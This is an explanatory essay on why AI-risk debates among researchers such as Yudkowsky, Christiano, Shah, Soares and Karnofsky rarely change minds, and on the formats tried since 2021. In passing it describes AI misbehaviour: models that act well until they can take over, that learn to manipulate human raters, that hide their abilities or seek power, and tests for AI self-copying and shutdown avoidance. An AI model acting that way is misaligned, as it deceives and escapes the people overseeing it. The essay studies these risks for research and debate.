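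The next day Shah found that he had misread an important claim. Yudkowsky had said that an AI's plan could be dangerous even if humans carried it out. Shah had taken this to mean that any plan for building nanotechnology was dangerous, whoever wrote it. He now realised that Yudkowsky was making a more specific claim, that letting people read a superintelligence's plan adds no safety because the AI could choose one that convinces them and still kills them.

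By 14 November Shah could list four arguments for expecting an AI to end up with bad goals. The first was that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are good. The second was that human feedback is unlikely to specify the right goal, and even small errors could be fatal. The third was that many bad goals would fit the feedback anyway, because an AI might behave well until it could take over. The fourth was that humans, the one example of a species that understands its own situation, don't pursue the goal evolution selected them for. Shah said he understood these arguments but didn't necessarily agree with them, and asked Yudkowsky whether they were his real reasons.

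Yudkowsky didn't answer until 21 February 2022, more than three months later. He had run out of energy, but when he reread the log he was unhappy that the series would end on an unanswered question. He argued first that training on a precise goal produces an AI whose own goals merely coincide with it under training conditions. In the same way, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they went on to build Moon rockets without trying to have as many descendants as possible. Second, he argued that people who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic mistakes, so an AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that manipulating the raters works.

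Shah had already listed many of these reasons, so his remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky was mostly about how strong they were. Explaining them better might not have changed much.

The participants also disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ngo blamed different attitudes towards high-level abstractions, a difference he found hard to pin down, let alone resolve. In MIRI's open discussion, Christiano said he and Yudkowsky did think about the future differently, and that he had joined the debate because he felt Yudkowsky was overselling his approach. But he thought a bigger problem was that they communicated so differently, partly because they had different skills, tastes and standards for a good discussion. Shah had suggested a more technical crux on 13 November, wondering whether people should put more trust in arguments about an AI's internal mechanisms or in arguments about what its training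 selects for, but he left the question for later.

If Christiano was right, a careful restatement of each view should have closed much of the gap. Soares accepted Shah's restatement, but that didn't close much of the gap between them. It might still have worked for Christiano and Yudkowsky, who never tried it.

Ngo proposed a different remedy, which was for someone to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to rederive his conclusions. He thought this would be more productive than further debate with Yudkowsky, which would probably run into the same underlying disagreements. That person might find new explanations, which could lead to clearer cruxes. Ngo had done something similar on a small scale five days earlier, when he argued Yudkowsky's side against Shah.

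In 2023 a LessWrong commenter reported some success with learning the views of both MIRI and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler as thoroughly as possible, then trying to match their concepts and intuitions. But people who spend months thinking in terms of a worldview may start to believe it because it has become familiar. To guard against this, they could write down beforehand which conclusions they expect to be able to derive, and later count the ones they can't.

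### Soares's hundred hours

Soares had tried to settle disagreements like these for years. In a 2023 essay on LessWrong, he explained why he had largely stopped. He estimated that he had spent about 100 hours trying to reach agreement with Christiano, though it could have been anywhere from 50 to 200. He had also spent roughly 40 hours with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson, all then at Open Philanthropy. These estimates total about 205 hours, though he warned that he had little confidence in any of them.

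Soares had tried plain arguing, discussion with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debate. He thought none of them noticeably sped up agreement on long-standing disputes, and he had not seen promising results from anyone else. Christiano had worked with MIRI's researchers and made a serious effort to understand them. If even he and Soares couldn't get much closer to agreeing, Soares saw little point in spending another hour on people who knew less about MIRI's views. He thought Christiano should probably reason the same way about him.

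Soares still recommended that people write up what they believed, and he occasionally debated opponents to find weak points in his own case. He accepted that entrenched people could make small shifts, and that these might add up. But he had given up on the idea, which had appealed to him in 2014, that people would agree if they stayed in a room together long enough. His summary, which he called hyperbolic, was that "you can convince plenty of people of things" but not particular people of particular things. An argument written for an opponent might convince a bystander instead.

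He said he had held this view since about 2017. So when he moderated the 2021 conversations, he probably didn't expect Ngo and Yudkowsky to convert each other.

The essay is weak evidence about debate in general, because it gives one man's recollections and has no comparison group. Soares took part in every conversation he counted, and he admitted he was no master of explaining his views, so a clearer explainer might have done better. He also picked people whose views were very far from his own, and nobody recorded what they believed before and after. With five people and at least four methods, he could hardly tell which method worked best.

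Even five complete failures would leave a lot of doubt about whether the method works. If it succeeded with 30 percent of people, it would fail with all five about 17 percent of the time. Even if it succeeded with 45 percent, it would fail with all five about 5 percent of the time. Soares could reasonably conclude that his next attempt wasn't worth the effort, but his experience can't show that nobody should try.

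Ngo's shift would probably have been hard to repeat. If every round of debate closed 15 percent of the remaining gap, four rounds would close nearly half of it. Soares and Christiano had time for many rounds, but by Soares's account they came nowhere near closing half the gap.

Soares also suggested that such disagreements last because smart, established people in the field "already agree about most things that can be cheaply tested". They argue about what remains, so their debates would look stubborn even if everybody reasoned well. This fits Christiano and Yudkowsky's search for bets, in which they kept finding that they expected the same things in the near future.

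One commenter was surprised that the number of hours was so low, given how much seemed to depend on the answers. A colleague of Soares at MIRI replied that Yudkowsky and others there had put in many hours too, and that a thousand hours on one opponent would take much of a year. The colleague thought researchers might agree more easily once they could express more of their arguments in established formal terms and rely less on intuition.

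### What readers took from the logs

Some bystanders were convinced, or at least more convinced. One, who had helped Bensinger edit an early version of the first Ngo–Yudkowsky log, reviewed it on LessWrong about a year and a half later. The reviewer thought it might be the best of the dialogues and said that much of what Yudkowsky and Soares argued seemed important and obvious.

The same person reviewed the log of 14 September and found parts of it frustrating, but the argument about predictions helped them see why most correct theories don't make amazing new predictions and instead unify predictions that people had already made for shallower reasons. Yudkowsky had failed to persuade Ngo of this in nearly an hour, so it is a good example of what Soares meant about bystanders. However, the reviewer was already sympathetic to Yudkowsky, and strengthening a view that someone already leans towards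 is much easier than changing it.

The reviewer also regretted not having acted on the arguments. Over the previous two years they had invested in a community whose plans, they now thought, assumed that Yudkowsky was wrong. They thought the community was far too optimistic about making progress on alignment by solving machine learning problems and staying on good terms with the companies building AI. They believed this had mostly made the world worse, and called it one of the biggest mistakes of their life. They believed engaging with the dialogues more closely, or discussing them more, would have prevented the mistake.

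Readers who accepted the pessimists' case found little in the logs about what to do next. One wrote in early 2022 that they had just finished all the conversations and had no questions "except maybe 'now what?'" A student starting a computer science doctorate asked Yudkowsky how someone like them could make a difference. He had no advice, because it was no longer clear to him what would. The reviewer wanted Yudkowsky to discuss next steps with Soares or Wentworth, who shared more of his assumptions, instead of spending another debate explaining why various ideas wouldn't work.

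Other readers drew the opposite conclusion. A commenter on the review of the first log argued that Yudkowsky had been "quite wrong", because GPT showed that an AI could be fairly intelligent without having goals of its own. But the commenter still saw a big problem, because tools have to wait for their users and companies would therefore feel pressure to replace them with agents and give the agents more and more control. OpenAI's use of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that this worry has held up better than the reassurance about goals.

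The logs seem to have worked as an introduction for newcomers. A commenter on Soares's essay had talked to several people who found the logs useful when they entered the field, because reading them helped explain why researchers disagreed. The commenter thought this might be most of the logs' value, rather than any effect on the speakers. In MIRI's open discussion, Wildeford admired the openness of publishing arguments that people usually have in private. Someone also offered about $230 for an audio version with a different voice for each speaker.

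Bensinger told Wildeford that he didn't plan to summarise the logs himself beyond a brief overview. He preferred responses that covered part of the material in depth, with readers explaining what had changed their minds and what they objected to. He had already announced that MIRI had found the format useful and would keep using it in 2022. In 2023 the colleague who answered the comment about Soares's hours called publishing the dialogues one of the most obviously useful things MIRI had done.

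MIRI was not a neutral judge of its own project, and people who comment on LessWrong aren't typical readers. They are also more likely to report that a long text changed their mind than that they gave up on it early. These accounts show that the logs influenced some people, but not how many or which side gained more.

### Jobs and funding

The reviewer who regretted trusting the field thought it didn't respond to the pessimists' arguments because "a lot of people's jobs and funding rely on these arguments being false". If Yudkowsky is right, nobody knows how to solve the problem, and it isn't obvious that more alignment organisations or student groups would help. People who believe this have little reason to build institutions together, while those who think the problem is tractable can share money, staff and projects, so they end up running the field.

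This could explain how a field can neglect arguments that many of its members accept, and the reviewer said that quite a large share of the people they talked to found Yudkowsky's case compelling. It does less to explain why the debates stalled. Shah had an obvious motive to reject Yudkowsky's model, because he worked at DeepMind on research that would be useless if the model were right. But he had also hoped to learn from the model, and he spent many hours trying to understand it.

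Shah could have been mistaken about his own motives. Raemon described a similar problem in MIRI's discussion. Someone used to tell him that the reasons he gave for his opinions were only rationalisations of a particular bias. The reasons seemed good when he examined them, but he eventually realised that he and the other person had both been right, because he had two motives at once. In the same way, a researcher at an AI company might have sound reasons for optimism and also find it convenient.

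The pessimists have incentives too. MIRI has built its reputation on the danger of AI, and it would lose much of its purpose if the danger turned out to be small. One commenter on Soares's essay claimed that if someone showed that AI would have human-friendly values by default, MIRI would throw a party and close. Another didn't believe MIRI would close, because less capable AIs could still kill people before a friendly one arrived to stop them.

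Nobody in these exchanges had data that could separate motives from reasons. It would help to know whether researchers become more pessimistic after they leave AI companies, and whether people whose income doesn't depend on the answer are more pessimistic to begin with. Even then, a motive would only justify checking someone's arguments more carefully, because people with something to gain are often right.

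### A reason to ignore the field

One commenter on Soares's essay said it also explained why many machine learning engineers don't engage with arguments for a high chance of doom. From a distance, these engineers see a field that has disagreed about basic matters for years. They see that many of its theories make no distinctive predictions, and that it will carry on however well anyone criticises one part of it. The commenter thought a busy engineer could reasonably take this as a sign that something was wrong with how the field reasoned.

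The first reply was that alignment isn't unusual. People say that science advances one funeral at a time, and that debates persuade only the audience. The commenter who quoted the funeral saying later admitted to having no large body of rigorous evidence for it. The original commenter answered that alignment was still worse than most sciences because its researchers don't agree on what counts as good work. The commenter expected researchers in a field at that stage to eventually throw away more than 80 percent of their work. Someone else added that nobody can study extinction by experiment. Astronomers can use settled physics to work out what an asteroid would do, but people have to guess how far experiments on today's AI apply to much stronger systems.

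Another commenter worried that LessWrong collects arguments selectively. Suppose there are 50 pieces of evidence for doom and 500 against, and its users have found 25 of those for and 5 of those against. The evidence would be ten to one against doom, but readers would see five to one in favour. A critic replied that an imbalance doesn't prove bias, because it is also easier to find good arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat. Both were right, so the arguments have to be judged by their quality rather than their number.

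One commenter argued that anyone who has examined the arguments in detail can set aside the fact that others disagree, while outsiders who haven't should stay less certain. But this advice is safe only for people who have examined the arguments well. Ngo had made a related point in MIRI's discussion, in reply to Vaniver's complaint about people who only say things that are "not absurd". He said that other people will look like this to you if they know less than you do, but also if you are overconfident. You therefore can't tell from the impression which is the case.

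A bigger weakness in the engineer's argument is that the two sides agreed about a lot. If one doctor tells a patient that a lump has a 30 percent chance of being fatal and another says 95 percent, the patient has good reason to doubt their methods but would be foolish to ignore them both. The reader who asked Shah about the purpose of the conversations pointed out that nearly everyone involved seemed to give catastrophe more than a 5 percent chance, and thought this was already enough reason to work on global coordination. Bensinger replied that caring about the risk at all was a necessary but fairly small step, because many decisions depend on more than whether AI is dangerous. An engineer can take the danger seriously without knowing who won the debate, but has to take a side to choose between Shah's research and MIRI's.

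## Whether other formats did better

Since the 2021 debates, which took place over live chat, researchers have tried a jointly edited summary, essays and interviews by outsiders, an eight-week study with moderators, and a joint statement. The participants usually understood each other better afterwards, but few changed their minds. This suggests that live chat was not what kept the 2021 debaters apart.

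### A summary that both sides edited

In late 2022 Karnofsky sent Soares drafts of a blog series on AI risk. Soares answered one of them with notes that he later published as *Truth and Advantage*, and told Karnofsky that the series left out a key difficulty. They argued about it on Slack. Karnofsky then wrote a summary, which they revised until both were reasonably happy with it, and he published it in March 2023 as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. He thought they had probably spent longer on the summary than on the chat, which seemed sensible to him because trying to state something briefly is a good way to discover misunderstandings.

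Soares thought that training an AI to do original alignment research would very probably teach it to seek power and resources before it learned to reliably avoid obviously dangerous actions. Karnofsky thought this was possible but much less likely, at least with some training methods.

Karnofsky labelled each part of the post with the name of the person who believed it. He wrote the sections on Soares's view himself, and Soares added that he broadly endorsed them, though he would have used different words. Karnofsky and Soares had months for this exercise, which Soares had suggested to Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021, but nobody carried it out then.

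They also argued about a specific case, a simple training method that Karnofsky made up and considered unusually safe. He would think that humanity might just get lucky if the method had at least a 20 percent chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, and that people needed major breakthroughs if the chance was 10 percent or less. Soares confirmed that they agreed about what would follow if he was right.

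Their shared crux was whether an AI can become good enough to help much with alignment without first becoming dangerous. Ngo had named nearly the same crux in 2021. Karnofsky split their crux into two questions and thought the more important one was whether original research requires an AI to keep rethinking its own aims and methods.

Karnofsky and Soares also came close to agreeing on a test. Karnofsky proposed that Soares should become more hopeful if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 did really useful alignment research while still seeming silly in many ways, and everyone was still alive. To define "useful", he listed real papers and posts and set the bar at about the 20th percentile of that list for impressiveness. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if no such work appeared even though AIs were often lead authors on papers as interesting as an average one in *Science*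 or *Nature*.

Soares approved of being this explicit but doubted the signal would be clear, because people had often been hopeful about alignment work he considered obviously hopeless. Karnofsky saw the same problem. If he found an AI's paper impressive and Soares didn't, each would think events had proved him right.

The test has also become less useful over time. AI's recent results in mathematics are more impressive than an average paper in a good journal, so Karnofsky's half of the test has started to apply. But a reader reviewing the post nearly two years later noted that reinforcement learning had become much more important than it seemed when Karnofsky wrote it. If an AI produced an excellent alignment paper now, Soares could reply that it wasn't trained with 2023 methods.

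Karnofsky first understood this argument through the exchange, and he found it a lot more reasonable than the arguments from coherence, such as the money pump, that he had previously associated with this part of MIRI's case. But he wasn't sure his estimate of the chance of doom had changed at all, because he had expected to come across an argument about this good sooner or later.

Soares was about 85 percent confident of his claim. Karnofsky thought that someone who had worked through the question in much more detail might reasonably reach 70 percent. When Karnofsky asked where the confidence came from, Soares described an imaginary game in which two players take turns. One proposes a way the AI could go wrong after training, and the other describes training data that would have prevented it. Soares had played both sides in his head many times and usually found that the AI went wrong. He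 added, "i suspect that this is a frustrating answer". Karnofsky wasn't convinced that Soares had thought about it as well as he believed. Ngo had met the same obstacle in 2021, when Yudkowsky's confidence came from exercises he couldn't pass on.

One LessWrong reader thought the post might be the best public example they knew of a *double crux*, in which two people look together for a point that would change both their minds. The reader praised Karnofsky for trying to pass Soares's ideological Turing test, making clear who believed what, and suggesting what might settle the matter later, but found it scary that so many major disagreements remained.

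The format also made it easier for outsiders to find weak points in the arguments. The later reviewer pointed out that Karnofsky had given little support for one of his two main objections, and thought the other came down to "a battle of intuitions". A reader of the 2021 logs might need many hours to find similar weak points in Ngo's and Yudkowsky's arguments.

### Outsiders as writers and interviewers

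Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument about takeoff was scattered over blog posts, comments and chat logs, so in 2022 Scott Alexander rewrote it "as if it all happened at once" in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander sorted Yudkowsky's four objections into two kinds, which appear mixed together in the logs. Two of the objections could be true even if AI itself improves smoothly. Regulators might keep useful AI off the market until it is too late to matter, and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities. The other two are reasons to expect sudden improvement in AI. Somebody might discover a missing ingredient, or AI might start to improve AI. Someone who accepts only the first two should expect sudden effects on the world, but has no reason to reject Christiano's view of the technology.

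He also showed how both men could be describing the same curve. In his example, an AI's IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. When it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society, although the rate of progress hasn't changed.

Alexander had followed these arguments since Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson, but he learned only by talking to Christiano that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Christiano and Yudkowsky were closer than their roles in their debate suggested.

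Alexander thought Yudkowsky and Christiano had both slipped into "reference class tennis", an old rationalist joke about people trading analogies back and forth. Yudkowsky compared AI to nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers' plane, which all arrived suddenly, while Christiano compared it to ships, chess programs and the Industrial Revolution, which developed gradually. Yudkowsky had concluded in 2013 that the possible analogies contradict each other too much to be a good guide, but he kept returning to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano persuaded Alexander not to give that comparison much weight.

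The debate shifted at least one bystander's view of one argument. A summary like this can't do much to change the debaters' views, and it depends on the writer's judgment. For example, Alexander had to guess that self-improvement was the subject Yudkowsky most wanted to discuss.

In their chat that year, Alexander interviewed Yudkowsky, working through a list of questions. He first asked why children punished for stealing usually learn not to steal, rather than only not to get caught. After an hour or so, he asked whether an engineer could get the same result by building a computer with the same structure as a brain and giving it the same experiences.

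Yudkowsky thought the answer was obviously no, but before explaining why, he checked whether Alexander agreed. Alexander had expected the answer to be yes, perhaps by definition. Within five minutes, Alexander found his mistake, which was treating what evolution learned over millions of years and what a child learns in a few as one process. He said he would have to reconsider all his thoughts on the subject, and they took a break.

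Ngo had also mostly asked questions, but he was defending a position, and a debater who admits confusion seems to lose ground. Alexander could admit it without that risk, and he dropped several topics as soon as he doubted they were worth the time. This made the interview clearer, but no one was trying to settle anything, and Alexander never stated a view of his own that Yudkowsky could have changed.

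### An eight-week study with forecasters

The most thorough attempt at another format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from April to May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes it. Participants were asked for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

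The study had eleven sceptics and eleven "concerned" participants. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in an earlier tournament, and nine were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The concerned group's first estimates ranged from 4 to 65 percent, with a median of 25, so most were closer to Shah than to Yudkowsky. The study compared worried people with sceptics, so it isn't direct evidence of what would happen between pessimists and moderates.

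The organisers chose people who were good at collaborating and gave them far more structure than anyone had in 2021. Sceptics first read Karnofsky's essays and other background material. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the online forum when people became combative. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31.

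| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the concerned group's odds were still 208 times the sceptics' at the end, down from 333 times at the start.

Even the changes that did occur probably owed little to the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which had just come out. Only one cited anything like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Every participant took part in the debates, so there was no comparison group of similar people who only followed the news.

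Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes that would resolve by 2030. They turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts and studied four in depth. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

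There is a mathematical reason why one crux seldom closes much of a gap. Suppose a worried person puts catastrophe at 25 percent and a sceptic puts it at 1 percent, and both give some warning sign a 20 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, they will go up to 45 and 4 percent. If it doesn't, they will go down to 20 and 0.25. The gap will be 41 points in the first case and 19.75 in the second, which gives an average of

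0.2 × 41 + 0.8 × 19.75 = 24 points.

If two people agree on how likely a sign is, and the worried one will stay more worried whether or not it appears, they should expect the gap between them to be as large afterward as it is now. They can expect the answer to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the sign is. Christiano and Yudkowsky had this difficulty because they agreed about most of the near future.

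In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters also often agreed about short-term progress in AI. When they disagreed, both were sometimes wrong. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the explanation that the groups had simply misunderstood each other. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. This counts against the idea that a few dozen hours of good explanation would close such gaps. It doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's claim that some concepts require long practice, because nobody asked the sceptics to do that practice.

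Much of the remaining disagreement was about evidence, as it had been between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. They also started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

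The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the world by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. If the participants had discussed only the next few decades, they could easily have missed how much of their dispute was about timing.

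### A joint list of agreements

In April 2025 two teams published different forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described in "AI 2027" how AI might soon take over AI research and become superintelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor later tried to explain in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, why a middle ground between the two forecasts was hard to find.

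Members of the two teams debated each other at least three times, and in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project argued against six of the other side's claims. In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop where people spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. Like Christiano and Yudkowsky before them, they found none, which surprised everyone.

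Carlini then drafted a list of points the teams agreed on, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. The result was *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The teams agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for secret, rapid improvements in AI. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that it would remain a normal technology until it reached "strong AGI", the stage at which it could do virtually everything top human experts can do.

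This was a list of beliefs the teams already shared, so it doesn't show that anyone had moved. But it contained something close to a test. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Kokotajlo's team thought it more likely than not that companies would do this. The exchange therefore didn't quite meet the definition of a stall, although the answer may come too late to help anyone prepare. Both teams wanted measures that would distinguish the two futures earlier, and said they were still working on them.

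A joint statement can still be wrong, and some of the agreement in this one didn't last long. The authors all expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that even then AI would not discover new science on its own. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the second forecast already looks wrong for mathematics. Kokotajlo abandoned the first within about a year.

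### A misunderstanding in writing

Slow written exchanges can go wrong too. After Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill posted a short critical review on Twitter. Bensinger answered at length in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which described MacAskill as more or less asking governments to sit back and let superintelligence happen.

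Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought this was a caricature and at first suspected Bensinger of being partly dishonest. He then wrote to Bensinger privately and decided he was genuinely confused. Shlegeris asked how he had read MacAskill's sentence calling the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said it hadn't stood out to him, and that it might have been a polite way to describe a risk of 1 in 10,000. Bensinger had also been picturing MacAskill as he remembered him from years before.

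MacAskill later confirmed that Bensinger had misunderstood him. He put the risk at 1 to 10 percent, supported monitoring the computing power used for AI, and wanted people to pursue many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI down once it begins to improve itself.

Shlegeris thought this kind of mistake was common at MIRI. In his experience, when someone says that things will probably be fine because of some consideration, people there often hear a claim that some plan guarantees success. Yudkowsky had similarly taken Ngo's hopeful lesson from Covid as a forecast in 2021. Bensinger made the mistake even though he had as long as he liked to read one short review, so it doesn't depend on typing quickly.

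Shlegeris also suggested an easy way for Bensinger to check his summaries in future, which was to have AI models compare them with the original text. Shlegeris had done this with Bensinger's summary and the review, and the models rated the summary inaccurate and unfair. Checking with MacAskill, as Karnofsky had with Soares, would have been better still.

The private chat cleared up only part of the confusion. Bensinger came away thinking that MacAskill might mostly agree that a slowdown would be good in principle. But by his own account, MacAskill leaned towards thinking that faster progress at the moment was mildly good. Bensinger still believed that most readers of the review would misread it as he had.

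Nobody changed their mind on the main question. MacAskill saw no good argument that takeover was overwhelmingly likely. Bensinger said MIRI cared far more about agreeing on what to do than about whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or higher. Shlegeris replied that the book had made the stronger claim its central message, so reviewers were right to respond to it.

### A debate with less to debate

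On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower progress. They had probably heard each other's arguments before. According to a notice in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the trading firm Jane Street had invited both to an October panel revisiting its 2011 debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, wrote that he had expected a debate but that the participants agreed on much more than he thought they would. He began by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying he expected people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially. In a written exchange, that mistake might have lasted for weeks.

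Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether AI would improve itself so fast that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20 percent chance and Kokotajlo more than 50. Both thought the difference wasn't huge and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. They also disagreed about how kindly very powerful AIs would treat people, and about how much the good behaviour of current AIs shows about that.

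Unlike most of the 2021 forecasts, these have a date and a probability. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55 percent, the arrival of such AI before 2029 would favour him by 2.75 to 1 (55 ÷ 20), and its failure to arrive would favour Erdil by about 1.8 to 1 (80 ÷ 45). Kokotajlo also predicted superintelligence for 2027, while Erdil predicted AI that could beat any game on the video game store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

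But neither man reported changing his mind, and they may have agreed so much because they started closer together than Ngo and Yudkowsky. Erdil expected full automation only around 2040, so the two still disagreed by more than a decade about its timing.

### Who moved, and why

| Case | Procedure | Time spent | Movement in views | Shared crux or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Soares, 2022–23 | Chat, then a jointly revised summary | Longer on the summary than the chat | Karnofsky took one argument more seriously | A crux, and a test that Soares doubted |
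| Alexander's essay, 2022 | An outsider rewrote the debate | Not recorded | Alexander gave one analogy less weight | None |
| Alexander and Yudkowsky, 2022 | Interview with a list of questions | An afternoon | Alexander corrected one confusion | None |
| Forecasting study, 2023 | Moderated calls, forum and forecasts | Medians of 80 and 31 hours | Small, and mostly not due to argument | One of the best cruxes was expected to close about 5 percent of the gap by 2030 |
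| Joint statement, 2025 | Workshop, then a shared draft | Two days, plus rewriting | None reported | Strong AGI within ten years |
| Bensinger and MacAskill, 2025 | Essay, private chat, public reply | Not recorded | None on the size of the risk | None |
| Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2026 | Hosted discussion | About an hour and a half | None reported | Dated forecasts |

Nobody assigned these people to formats at random, so the table can't show how much each format helped. People who agree to write a joint statement are probably easier to reconcile than people who would refuse. Still, the results fit Soares's gloomy view that no format speeds up agreement much.

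Alignment researchers may not be unusual in this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to classify. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often gained a more detailed idea of when each side was right.

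The largest recent change of mind was Patel's own. Two weeks before he hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly within a year. Earlier in the year he had thought it was at least the better part of a decade away. He said he had spent the previous three months debating people about this and watching AI's progress in fields such as mathematics, where people can check the answers. He also thanked Larsen for working with him on much of the essay. Debate may well have helped, but it coincided with months of striking news, and Patel changed his mind about when superintelligence would arrive, not about whether anyone could align it.

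Christiano also sounded more alarmed by then. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview that Patel (2026) published on 16 November, he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. He wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised his view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. This may be less of a change than it seems, since in 2022 he had already put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

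It brings him closer to Yudkowsky on how urgent the problem is. But he doubted that any single current method had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hoped that AIs would work out the rest while rapidly improving themselves. Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that relying on AI for this would be especially dangerous.
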